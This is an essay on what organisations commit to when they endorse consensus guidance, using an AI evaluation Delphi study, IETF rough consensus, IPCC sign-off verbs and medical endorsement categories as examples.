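# What organisations endorse when they endorse consensus guidance

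## Consensus guidance and what it means to endorse it

Consensus guidance is a set of recommendations that experts or other interested parties produce through a structured procedure for finding what they broadly agree on. Medicine and internet engineering have used it for decades. AI governance adopted it more recently, especially for evaluations, which are tests in which researchers give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An endorsement is a public statement of support by a person or organisation. Endorsers often don't say whether they support the process that produced the guidance, the document as a whole, or only some of the recommendations.

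Suppose the organisers of such a project ask an AI laboratory to put its logo under 27 recommendations on evaluations. The laboratory's testing staff want shared practices and think the organisers did careful work, but they think two of the recommendations are wrong. One is to use a single report template for every kind of test, which they consider too rigid. The other is to publish material that they believe helps people reproduce a dangerous capability. Readers may conclude that the laboratory holds all 27 to be correct if it signs, or that it opposes the effort if it declines. Both conclusions would be mistaken, and the laboratory can't explain its position with a logo alone.

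The request is real, although the laboratory is imaginary. Evals-Consensus, a project on AI evaluation practices, launched its guidance in June 2026 with a public statement that, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), individuals and organisations worldwide signed. The two objections are also realistic. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute of talks among ten government members and industry, lists the flexibility of report templates and the limits of what testers should share as open questions.

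### Why AI governance relies on voluntary guidance

Guidance is voluntary when no law obliges anyone to follow it. How much of AI governance is voluntary varies by place. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts mandatory requirements in the European Union with voluntary frameworks in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document signalled no government regulation for now and listed steps the companies said they would take voluntarily, including working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Such a promise leaves much open, including what the evaluator should test and what counts as an adequate report.

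A legislature would find it hard to settle such details by statute because the science of evaluation is still developing. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than one hundred experts, which found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance at each stage. Authors can usually revise guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law, which is an advantage while the methods are this unsettled.

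Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. ALTER (2026), an Israeli research organisation that seconded a staff member to Evals-Consensus, argues that slow standards work matters because governments, companies and courts later rely on its terms when deciding whether an organisation met expected practice. ALTER has a stake in this claim, since standards are its main business. But the claim is plausible, because anyone judging whether a company took reasonable care needs some description of what careful companies do.

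Panels of experts write some of this guidance, such as Evals-Consensus. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists its contributors, applies a similar idea to research priorities. A project overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) describes a working group on biological misuse that will contribute to voluntary guidance on methods and reporting. The group will not certify evaluations, or audit or endorse any organisation's safety framework. Experts can therefore help write guidance without vouching for the organisations that use it. Those organisations also don't have to agree with every line.

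Industry bodies also write guidance, and the subjects they choose reflect their place in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, concentrates on how to design tests. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, for example, urges testers to consult subject specialists on risks outside their own expertise. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for outside evaluators, published a letter in September 2026 on companies' obligations to the evaluators they let in. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, has more than 100 signatories and calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

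Governments have their own channel, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI (2026) announced in July 2026 that the network had completed its first best-practice document. The document covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers (NAAIMES, 2026). Members keep their national positions while taking part in this work. CAISI (2026), the American institute in the network, noted that the "preliminary consensus" from a meeting it had hosted reflected many of its own efforts, and promised in the same release to keep advocating for US interests.

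### What standards bodies mean by consensus

The standard definition of consensus comes from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces it. The definition requires general agreement in which no important part of the concerned interests maintains "sustained opposition to substantial issues", and a process that seeks to take all parties' views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. This is weaker and more exact than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests that everybody agrees. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

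Whether an objection prevents consensus depends on the words "sustained", "substantial" and "important". A party that objects once and then lets the matter drop has not sustained its opposition, and a quarrel over wording is hardly substantial. The laboratory with two objections could therefore be part of an ISO consensus while believing both recommendations mistaken, as long as it stopped opposing them. If it kept opposing them, someone would have to judge whether the issue was substantial and whether the laboratory, or the interest it belonged to, was important. Under the ISO/IEC procedural rules, consensus also "requires the resolution of substantial objections", which makes it harder to proceed but leaves the same judgements to be made. Neither text includes the correctness of a standard in the meaning of consensus.

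The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers develop technical standards for the internet, makes decisions by what it calls rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the idea with the example of a chair who has to choose between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A, and several people object. When the chair asks about format B, even more people object, and the group looks deadlocked. It would be better to ask whether anyone cannot live with format A, and why. This distinguishes a choice that some people merely dislike from one that would not work. A participant who would have preferred something else but finds the choice acceptable is fully part of the consensus.

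Consensus is rough only when an objector remains unsatisfied. In Resnick's example, one engineer complains that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others agree, but they already have a lot of code that resembles X and think an untested alternative is too risky. The group must truly weigh the complaint and answer it, but doesn't have to accommodate it. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects. The engineer should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

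Resnick judges rough consensus by whether a serious technical objection remains unanswered, rather than by percentages. Earlier IETF documents had described it as the "dominant view" of a group, with 51% too little and 99% more than enough. Resnick holds that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might. For the same reason, he distrusts some apparent agreement. An objector who runs out of energy and tells the others to do what they want has capitulated, and two people who each drop an objection in exchange for the other's silence have left two problems unsolved. The drawback of this approach is that it depends on the chair, who, as Resnick accepts, can reach the wrong conclusion.

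### The Delphi method

Rough consensus needs a group that can argue and a chair it trusts. Large panels scattered across universities, companies and ministries often have neither, so their organisers tend to use a Delphi study instead. RAND (2023) describes the method as an iterative, anonymous and structured way to elicit expert views, often to generate a group consensus. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, list anonymity, repeated rounds of voting and controlled feedback as its defining features. They write about health research, where panels are used when evidence is limited, inconsistent or absent.

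The organisers begin by choosing a panel, which may include people who are not experts. Evals-Consensus sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) noted that people could nominate themselves. Self-nomination keeps organisers from hand-picking a friendly panel, but it also attracts people who already care about the subject and probably favour having guidance on it. Evals-Consensus also worked from what was in effect a preregistered protocol, a plan researchers put on record before collecting data.

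The panel then needs statements to rate. Traditionally, the panellists generate them in a first, brainstorming round. In a common modification, the organisers draw them from a literature review instead. Evals-Consensus prepared its study with a systematic review, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report evaluations, incorporates that review. Under the paper's codebook, reviewers extract any statement that recommends, cautions against, constrains or conditions how people run evaluations and audits, including remarks that only diagnose a common failure. They then classify, group and synthesise these statements into proposed practices. The codebook describes the result as material for a later Delphi process, "not a finalized standard". The reviewers therefore do a good deal of selecting and rewording before any panellist gives a rating.

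Each panellist then rates the statements anonymously, often on a nine-point scale. Logullo and colleagues explain that anonymity makes it harder for dominant or authoritative people to lead the group to a conclusion. After the round, the organisers show panellists the group's average rating beside their own, and panellists can change or keep their ratings in the next round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study of this kind, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. In a variant without rounds, software updates the group's ratings continuously, and panellists can return to change theirs while the survey is open.

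At the end the organisers apply a consensus threshold of their choosing. If *f* of *n* panellists rate a statement favourably and the threshold is *t*, the statement passes when *f*/*n* ≥ *t*. With 60 panellists and a threshold of 75%, a statement needs at least 45 favourable ratings to pass, so up to 15 panellists may think a statement that passes is wrong. Many organisers collect these panellists' reasons and redraft, but none of the method's three defining features requires anyone to answer them. In the IETF, by contrast, an unanswered technical objection blocks consensus however few people share it. The Delphi method does provide a record of how opinion was distributed. ALTER expects the Evals-Consensus results to be useful mainly because they will make both agreement and disagreement among experts easier to see.

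### Five relations to a piece of guidance

All these procedures can produce a consensus document that some of its contributors partly reject. Saying that an organisation "supports" such a document is therefore ambiguous. The organisation may have helped make it, endorsed the process, agreed with the results, adopted the guidance or complied with it, and it can do any one of these without doing the next.

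Taking part means contributing to the work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states that Australia "contributed to" the government network's guidance, which means only that Australia took part. A participant may even condemn the process. An IETF engineer who appeals a decision, arguing that the working group never considered a technical objection, has taken part but does not endorse how the group reached that decision.

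An organisation that endorses the process supports how the authors made the guidance, and supports its use, without claiming that every recommendation is right. Resnick describes an objector who understands why the group decided as it did and accepts the outcome, although the final product does not accommodate the objection. This objector can support the procedure and still think the group chose the worse protocol. The laboratory can likewise endorse the process while keeping its two objections.

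Agreeing with the results means judging that the recommendations are correct, individually or as a whole. It does not commit anyone to changing what they do. For example, the IETF community reached rough consensus that Resnick's principles were at least approximately right, but by his account many of its practices remained inconsistent with them. Reviewers raised a similar concern about a 2023 survey in which Jonas Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement among experts on what AI laboratories should do. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, which presents two commissioned reviews of the survey, lists the gap between abstract agreement and real-world implementation among the survey's limitations.

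An organisation adopts guidance when it decides to make the guidance part of its own rules, but its conduct may not follow those rules. For example, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) opposes judging researchers by the journals they publish in. A university might write the declaration into its promotion policy while its committees continue to rank candidates by journal. Under DORA's *Engagement and outreach policy for organizational signatories*, the declaration's organisers check that a signatory has made a public statement but do not accredit its compliance. Their board contacts a signatory when credible public information suggests that it is systematically violating specific principles.

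Finally, compliance means doing what the guidance says, and it requires none of the other four. DORA also seeks to publicise good practices at organisations that have never signed it. Similarly, a testing team that has never heard of Evals-Consensus may already document its evaluations as the guidance recommends, because its members think that is how to do the job.

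## How much agreement a consensus result contains

Anyone who asks an organisation to endorse consensus guidance is telling it that experts agree. Evals-Consensus reports that 121 people rated 32 practices for AI evaluations in two Delphi rounds. Consensus was reached on 27 of the practices and on 73 of the 109 sub-items that spell the practices out. That is a lot of agreement for a young field, but readers can't tell how much it amounts to without knowing where the practices came from and what the organisers counted as consensus.

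### Where the 32 practices came from

The systematic review behind the practices, which *Evaluation Cards* includes as an appendix, started with 748 sources, including 612 from a preprint server and 27 suggested by experts. After screening titles and abstracts, the reviewers kept only 42 of the 612 but all 27 of the experts' suggestions. The experts' share of the sources therefore rose from under 4% to about a quarter of the 103 that remained. This isn't improper, since the experts were asked for relevant papers, but it gave the people consulted early a good deal of influence over what the panel later saw.

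Further screening left 52 papers, from which two reviewers extracted 730 items. Only 16% stated a requirement, while 22% suggested ways to design a test and 18% described a challenge. The reviewers fitted their synthesis into existing frameworks and revised it after comments from evaluation researchers. They did not correct for differences of viewpoint between the papers because they wanted to keep the range of perspectives.

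The literature is also skewed towards the United States, where half of the papers had a corresponding author. Only one paper had a corresponding author in the Southern Hemisphere. Some of the reports came from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Staff of safety institutes and AI laboratories later sat on the panel, so some panellists may have rated advice that their own organisations had helped to publish.

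Survey respondents tend to agree with statements taken from the literature. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) put 43 requirements drawn from published work to 128 respondents, who agreed in 81% of the 5,504 ratings and disagreed in 6%. This is roughly what one would expect, since someone had already judged each requirement worth publishing. Because the respondents were rating advice already in circulation, the result is little evidence of how they would have received a new and demanding proposal.

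### What the panel agreed on

The organisers sorted participants into four groups: academics and civil society, AI laboratories and industry, auditors and outside evaluators, and safety institutes and regulators. Participants were not speaking for their employers, so a rating from someone at a laboratory isn't the laboratory's position. The protocol was preregistered. If a preregistered protocol fixes the threshold for consensus in advance, organisers can't choose one after seeing the ratings, when they could easily pick a figure that most of the practices clear.

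About 84% of the practices reached consensus, but only 67% of the sub-items that set out their details did. This may be because nearly everyone can accept that evaluators should document how they ran a test, but a sub-item that specifies what to publish, and when, gives people something to disagree about. An organisation that reads only the 27 headings before deciding whether to endorse them misses the details, on which there was less agreement.

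The organisers classed three of the five practices that fell short as contested, one as trending towards inclusion and one as having no consensus. The groups split over piloting, which means trying a test on a small scale before the full run, and over readiness checks that an outsider can verify. Both take time before an evaluation has produced any result. Laboratories and evaluators do most of this work, while regulators and the public benefit from a test that someone has checked. This could explain why people in different jobs disagree, although a rating doesn't show the motive behind it. *Evaluation Cards* illustrates a related difficulty. It leaves pilot runs and pre-run commitments out of its reporting fields because evaluators seldom publish any trace of them, and requiring them would discourage evaluators from using the cards at all.

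Dissent is more serious when it is concentrated in one group than when the same number of dissenters are spread across the panel. If 30 of 120 panellists reject a practice, they may simply hold a minority view found in every group, but if they make up the entire laboratory group, the practice is being rejected by the people who would have to carry it out. Agreement across the whole panel would be 75% in both cases.

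### What the thresholds permit

The study's thresholds therefore apply to groups. At least 50% of every group must rate a practice as strongly recommended or required, and more than 70% must do so in at least two groups.

If each of the four groups has 30 members, a practice can meet the floor with 15 favourable ratings per group, even though the other 60 of the 120 people did not rate it strongly recommended or required. Those 60 could include people who don't oppose the practice, such as someone who considers piloting sensible in most cases but wouldn't press it on every team.

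The supermajority condition sets a higher threshold than the floor but applies it to only two of the four groups. More than 70% of 30 people means at least 22, so 44 favourable ratings across two groups are enough, even if nobody in the other two gives one. A practice can therefore meet the supermajority condition without meeting the floor. If every group stands at exactly half, the practice meets only the floor. How much agreement a pass represents depends on how the protocol combines the two conditions.

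| What a practice must meet | Fewest favourable ratings in each group of 30 | Total out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% floor alone | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 60 (50%) |
| The supermajority condition alone | 22, 22, 0, 0 | 44 (37%) |
| Both | 22, 22, 15, 15 | 74 (62%) |

The more natural reading is that both conditions are required, because sorting people into groups would have little point if a practice could reach consensus when two of the groups unanimously opposed it. However, the label "trending towards inclusion" suggests that the organisers graded their results, and they may have used the two conditions for different grades. Anyone who relies on the word "consensus" here should check the protocol, because the loosest and strictest readings differ by 30 people in 120.

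Real groups are rarely equal in size. The floor guarantees that at least half the panel is favourable, or at least 61 of 121 people, however the organisers divide it. The supermajority condition alone guarantees much less. If two of the groups had only 10 and 15 members, 8 favourable ratings in the first and 11 in the second would satisfy it, and those 19 people are under 16% of the panel.

The floor can also block a practice that has very wide support. With four groups of 30, a practice fails if three groups favour it unanimously but only 14 people in the fourth do, even though 104 of the 120 (87%) are in favour. Each group has a veto, much as the ISO/IEC definition of consensus protects any important part of the interests concerned. The drawback is that the outcome depends on how the organisers define the groups. If they had put auditors and academics in one group, a favourable majority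 might have outvoted a block of sceptical auditors.

Other studies use different thresholds. *What Should I Do?* (2026), which tested guidelines for using AI in software engineering, calls 70% a commonly accepted level of consensus. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) describes a stricter Delphi panel on how to validate surgical AI, whose organisers kept only items with agreement above 80%. But they could count only the experts who answered, and participation ranged from 46% to 70% over six rounds, with 60% in the last. At 60% participation, 80% agreement among those who answer amounts to 48% of the panel. The experts who didn't answer may well have agreed too, but their views are unknown.

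The choice of whom to count can matter as much as the percentage. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares several ways of scoring the same 100 human group discussions of a reasoning problem. Full consensus occurred in 24% of the groups when the researchers carried forward each member's last tracked solution, in 52% of the 98 eligible groups when they used the answers members had submitted, and in 57% of all the groups when they left out members who never posted a message.

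### Ratings without a verdict

A Delphi study can end without declaring consensus on anything. RAND developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to help researchers explore whether experts agreed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes Delphi panels as one way to grade AI companies' safety policies. In its design, repeating the rounds until the panel reaches consensus is optional, and the final report covers disagreements as well as agreements.

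The study of AI risks by Noetel and more than a hundred co-authors, which appeared in the same month as the Evals-Consensus guidance, does something similar. The 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at several levels of severity over the next five years. The paper reports the averages and the spread, and doesn't pass or fail any risk. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The paper highlights the 18 risks whose average exceeded 10% if organisations carry on as they are, but it describes 10% as a reference level for comparison and warns that small changes in the definitions of severity could move a risk above or below it.

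Where the study refers to consensus, it defines it by how close the ratings are to one another. At least 90% must fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% must fall exactly on it. If all 272 experts answer a question, at least 245 must be within one point of the median, including at least 164 exactly on it. A panel could meet this standard by agreeing that some group bears hardly any responsibility for a risk. The Evals-Consensus thresholds, by contrast, count only support, so if four groups all considered a practice pointless, it would fail despite their complete agreement.

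The paper credits many of the 272 experts as authors, but the study did not ask them to endorse the averages. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% can share the author list with one who put it at 60% without either contradicting themselves. Evals-Consensus is guidance, so it has to tell testers what to do. Its organisers therefore had to turn a range of ratings into a list of practices, which hides the fact that some people rated a practice lower.

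### How the panel and the wording can produce agreement

Organisers apply a consensus threshold only to the people who are still taking part. Suppose the threshold is 50% and 14 people in a group of 30 favour a practice. That is 47%, so the practice fails. If two of the other 16 lose patience and skip the final round, support becomes 14 out of 28, or exactly 50%, and the practice passes although nobody has changed their mind. People who dislike a project are probably more likely to drop out than people who like it, so this kind of error tends to favour consensus.

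Recruitment has a similar effect before the first rating. AI evaluation is a small field, and the same names recur. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces David Manheim as the consensus project's head of methodology. Manheim is also an author of *Evaluation Cards* and of the study of AI risks. Anka Reuel, the first author of *Evaluation Cards*, took part in the risk study as an expert. Such overlap is hard to avoid when few people know the subject, but it makes agreement between two panels in this field weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected panels.

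Panellists also influence one another between rounds, which is the point of showing them the group's ratings. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that participants might move towards the views of "leading" experts rather than the best arguments. Its design may be especially prone to this because it includes a workshop between the ratings, where participants can presumably tell who is arguing for what. A fully anonymous survey reduces the problem, but a panellist who sees that 80% disagree may still give way without having heard a reason.

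The organisers can also change the statement until people accept it. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a guideline on AI in healthcare, reports doing this. Its experts disagreed, for example, over whether developers should evaluate a tool at several clinical centres or locally, and whether they must systematically test it against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail). The experts' feedback resolved several of the disputes, mainly through refinements to the wording. The organisers documented and summarised the remaining disagreements for later discussion.

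Rewording a statement can be a legitimate way to reach agreement. Two people may disagree over "systematic" testing because one takes it to mean testing every release and the other testing every product, and a clearer sentence resolves the misunderstanding. But a vaguer sentence can also produce agreement. If "evaluators should pilot every test" becomes "evaluators should consider a pilot where appropriate", a tester who never runs pilots can vote for it without changing anything. The consensus percentage would rise, but the guidance would require less of its readers. Outsiders can tell whether rewording clarified or weakened a statement only by comparing the drafts.

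Rating scales cause a related loss. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi studies and similar methods for losing conditional judgements. An evaluator may think that a pilot is essential before an expensive test of an autonomous agent but wasteful before a quick internal check. No single rating can express that opinion. If the evaluator answers "strongly recommended" with the expensive test in mind, the organisers will record support for piloting in general.

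Sometimes a rating mostly reflects a problem with the question. The study of AI risks also asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but its table of harms had no category for harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to use the category for human and civil rights and adapt it where appropriate. Several replied that their ratings expressed uncertainty about the framing, not a judgement of how much the risk mattered. The researchers left this risk out of their main chart of severity. They could identify the problem only because they had collected written comments along with the ratings.

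### What a consensus study should disclose

Outsiders can detect most of these effects if organisers report what they did. Medicine has a standard for such reports. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a checklist of 35 items, most of them about methods, which was itself developed through a Delphi process. Researchers who follow it explain how they chose and recruited the panel, where the statements came from, and how they defined consensus. They report how many people responded at each step, which statements they changed or removed and why, and where they departed from their protocol. They also disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and name any endorsing organisations and their roles.

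Each of these disclosures addresses a problem described above. Response figures for each round would show the drop in responses when two people lost patience. A record of changed statements would show whether "every test" had become "where appropriate". The item on endorsing organisations is useful because an organisation that helped choose the panel or write the statements is in a different position from one that only read and approved of the finished guidance.

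The checklist covers only reporting, so it doesn't set a threshold or specify who belongs on a panel. Researchers who recruited only their friends could comply fully by reporting that they had done so. The checklist was also written for biomedicine, and AI projects are not obliged to use it. For guidance with group thresholds like those of Evals-Consensus, the most useful disclosure is the size of each group and its ratings of each practice, which is a little more than a general checklist covers. The laboratory that objects to a single report template could then see whether other laboratories shared its objection.

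### The public statement

The panel provided the ratings. A separate public statement, with its own supporters, accompanied the guidance. According to the AI Evaluation Digest, the statement's signatories indicate cross-sector support for guidance that can give the field common knowledge and help it avoid preventable failures. The digest does not reproduce the statement, name the signatories or explain what signing means.

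That description has too little detail to support any conclusion about the 27 practices. It is unclear from the digest whether signing meant accepting each practice, agreeing to follow any of them, or only welcoming the project. Nor can the signatories be added to the 121 participants to show wider agreement, because the participants rated practices one at a time and in confidence, whereas the signatories publicly signed a single text. The two groups may also overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

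## Degrees of endorsement, from taking note to adoption

Endorsements vary in what they cover, how strong they are and what reservations they include. An endorsement may cover the process, the whole document or chosen parts. Its strength depends mostly on the verb the organisation uses, which may be "note", "welcome", "accept", "endorse" or "adopt". In a reservation, the organisation states what it does not accept.

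Each of these can vary independently. A ministry can warmly endorse the way a panel worked and merely take note of what it wrote. The laboratory with two objections can endorse all 27 recommendations with two reservations, or endorse 25 of them by name. It supports the same 25 either way, but readers can tell that it considered and rejected the other two only if it states the reservations.

Diplomats, doctors and companies use the verbs loosely, and sometimes in conflicting ways. The meanings below are narrow enough to keep them apart.

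| Verb | What the organisation states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Takes note of | It has received the document or knows that it exists | Whether the document is any good |
| Welcomes | It is glad to have the document and considers it a useful contribution | Whether the findings or recommendations are right |
| Accepts | The document meets a stated standard, such as balance or sound method | Whether each statement in it is right |
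| Endorses | It publicly supports the document and its use | Whether it agrees with every part, and whether it will follow the document itself |
| Adopts | It has made the guidance part of its own rules | Whether its staff comply |

Any of these verbs can apply to something narrower than the whole document. For instance, an organisation can welcome only the authors' efforts, or endorse one chapter, just as AI companies can sign single chapters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A stronger verb also does not always imply the weaker ones. A hospital may adopt a guideline because its insurer insists on it, even though its doctors think the guideline is mediocre.

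### How the climate panel defines its verbs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member countries and assesses published research on the climate. Scientists write its reports and governments sign them off. The IPCC's procedures (2013) use three verbs for this sign-off, depending on how closely governments have gone through the text.

Approval means that governments have discussed and agreed the text line by line, as they do for a Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Adoption means that they have endorsed a text section by section. They use it mainly for the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which runs to 30–50 pages, and delegates consider roughly a page or less at a time. Acceptance applies to the full scientific reports. It means that the material "presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject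 matter", though governments have not gone through it line by line.

Adoption in this sense differs from adoption in the table, because no government changes its own rules when the panel adopts a text. A reader told that 195 countries "adopted" a climate report could easily think they had promised to act on it.

The weaker verb is used because the full reports are too long and technical for delegates to rewrite in a meeting. The lead authors therefore remain responsible for the content of their chapters. The front cover of an accepted report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". After acceptance, the authors may make only minor editorial changes and those needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary. The summary, which governments negotiate, can therefore lead to changes in chapters that scientists wrote. The rules limit this by requiring that the summary be consistent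 with the facts in the full report and that the lead scientists be consulted about it.

The panel applies none of the three verbs to some of its publications. A technical paper must state at the beginning that the panel has not considered it for acceptance or approval, and its authors can put differing views raised in the final government review in a footnote. When the panel only co-sponsors a workshop, the proceedings must include a disclaimer that co-sponsorship does not imply endorsement of any conclusion.

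An organisation could treat the Evals-Consensus guidance in a similar way. Its staff could review and approve each of the 27 practices, then accept the much longer list of sub-items as a fair account of good practice without vouching for each one. Readers would then know which parts the organisation had checked.

### Accepting a report without endorsing its findings

The IPCC's definitions were tested in October 2018, when governments met in Incheon, South Korea, to sign off a special report on global warming of 1.5 °C. The parties to the UN climate convention had asked for the report when they concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018), the special report drew on more than 6,000 references, and delegates spent the week going through its summary line by line. They argued through the last night about whether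 the summary should mention the Paris Agreement.

On the final afternoon the chair invited the panel to accept the result. Saudi Arabia expressed "substantial disagreement" with the summary's references to the Paris Agreement and with the full report's references to national climate pledges. It probably chose that phrase deliberately, because the IPCC's rules require the panel to note any substantial disagreements before accepting a report. Saudi Arabia also listed sections that it considered outside the panel's mandate. The United States made a broader statement, saying that the panel's acceptance of the report did not imply US endorsement of the findings and that approval of the summary did not imply endorsement of all its key messages. The chair said that the statements would go into the record of the session, and the panel then accepted the report.

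The United States' statement about the full report is consistent with the rules. Acceptance means that the panel judges the report comprehensive, objective and balanced, not that it agrees with the findings. The panel accepts a report collectively, and a member can let the acceptance pass without agreeing. A government that does so can still dispute a finding, but will find it awkward to complain later that the report was one-sided.

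The summary is harder to disown, because approval means line-by-line agreement and US delegates were present. But under the rules, approval also signifies that the summary is consistent with the full report. A delegate can agree that a sentence accurately summarises a chapter while thinking that the chapter is wrong. On that reading, the US position was coherent but not very informative. Saudi Arabia specified what it rejected in a reservation, but the United States attached a general disclaimer, so readers couldn't tell whether it rejected one key message or nearly all of them.

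Back in Washington, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency thanked the authors for their work but repeated that the delegation's sign-off was not an endorsement of the content, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Thanking people for a report is a courtesy and does not imply support for anything in it. Two months later, diplomats tried to build a compromise on the same distinction between courtesy and support.

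### The dispute over "welcoming" the report

When the parties to the climate convention met in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, their scientific and technical advisory body had to decide how to respond to the 1.5 °C report. Its chair, Paul Watkinson, had drafted a paragraph in which the body "noted" the report and "welcomed" the efforts of the experts who wrote it. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), a blog post by a critic of the negotiations, transcribes the argument that followed.

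The Maldives, speaking for an alliance of small island states, insisted on welcoming the report itself. Its delegate argued that governments had requested the report and had already accepted it as comprehensive, objective and balanced, so refusing to welcome it made no sense. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) lists the European Union, Canada, Norway, the least developed countries and others on the same side. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed the change. The United States was ready to accept the chair's draft and repeated its statement from October.

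The State Department told CNN (2018) that the United States would note the report and express appreciation to the scientists, but would not welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement of the report". Russia's delegate also saw no need to welcome the report, while very much welcoming the authors' work. A delegate from St Kitts and Nevis replied that it was "ludicrous" for a body to be unable to welcome a report it had requested.

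By the meanings in the table, the State Department was wrong, because a government can welcome a report without vouching for its findings. But the countries that wanted the word "welcome" also wanted more than courtesy. After the talks failed, the Maldives read out a statement for the small island states saying that the report "and its findings" must guide the convention's future work. So the US delegation had some reason to think that others would treat a welcome as support for the findings.

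After a huddle of more than an hour, Watkinson proposed deleting the sentence that noted the report. The body would still welcome the experts' efforts, with the report's title moved to a footnote to that phrase. This gave the small island states very little, since the original draft had already welcomed the efforts. The European Union rejected the proposal because it wanted clear language welcoming IPCC reports, including future ones. Colombia, the Maldives and Ethiopia also rejected the proposal. Because the parties failed to agree, the item went to the next session, in June 2019, under the convention's rules.

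The full conference agreed on different wording the following week. Its final decision "welcomes the timely completion" of the report, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a US research organisation (C2ES (2018)), and negotiators removed language summarising the key findings. The small island states and their allies got the verb they wanted, but it applied only to the report being finished on time. Read literally, the decision was one that even a government that thought every finding was false could accept.

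The decision also "invited" countries to use the report in later talks, as Climate Diplomacy pointed out. The invitation may have mattered more than the welcome, because delegates could cite it when they wanted to bring the science into a negotiation. REDD-Monitor doubted that the original wording would have made any difference to the climate crisis. That doubt is fair, since neither "noted" nor "welcomed" obliged anyone to cut emissions. But the European Union's concern about future reports suggests that at least some delegates expected the choice of verb to set a precedent.

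### Categories of endorsement in medicine

Other organisations routinely ask medical societies to endorse their guidelines, and some societies have set up fixed categories for responding. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) first checks whether an outside guideline is relevant to family doctors and transparent about its methods. Under the AAFP's *Clinical practice guideline manual*, reviewers then independently assess the evidence, the clarity of the recommendations, their fit with family medicine and the handling of conflicts of interest. A commission considers the reviews and makes a recommendation to the academy's board.

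The academy endorses a guideline that fully meets its criteria. It gives an "affirmation of value" to one it considers useful but that misses some of the criteria or contains recommendations it cannot endorse. It can also decline to endorse, or stay silent. If it stays silent, an outsider can't tell whether it ever looked at the guideline. The academy posts only the guidelines it has endorsed or affirmed.

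The Ohio Academy of Family Physicians reported two decisions by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). The AAFP gave an affirmation of value to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Jennifer Frost, a medical director at the AAFP, explained that this category recognises a guideline's value when the academy may not have full confidence in its methodology. The AAFP gave neither an endorsement nor an affirmation of value to a guideline on high blood pressure from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and nine other bodies. It had not helped to write that guideline, and it continued to endorse an older one from 2014.

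An affirmation of value is more precise than a logo alone, but an academy may give one because it distrusts how the authors weighed the evidence, or because it considers the methods sound but thinks two of the recommendations are wrong. The label can be the same in both cases, so doctors have to read the academy's summary to find out which parts to be careful with.

The American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (AAPM&R) judges a document primarily by the quality of the procedures used to develop it, including how well the authors linked evidence to recommendations. Recommendations that rest solely on expert consensus can receive an affirmation of value but not an endorsement, however large the majority that supported them.

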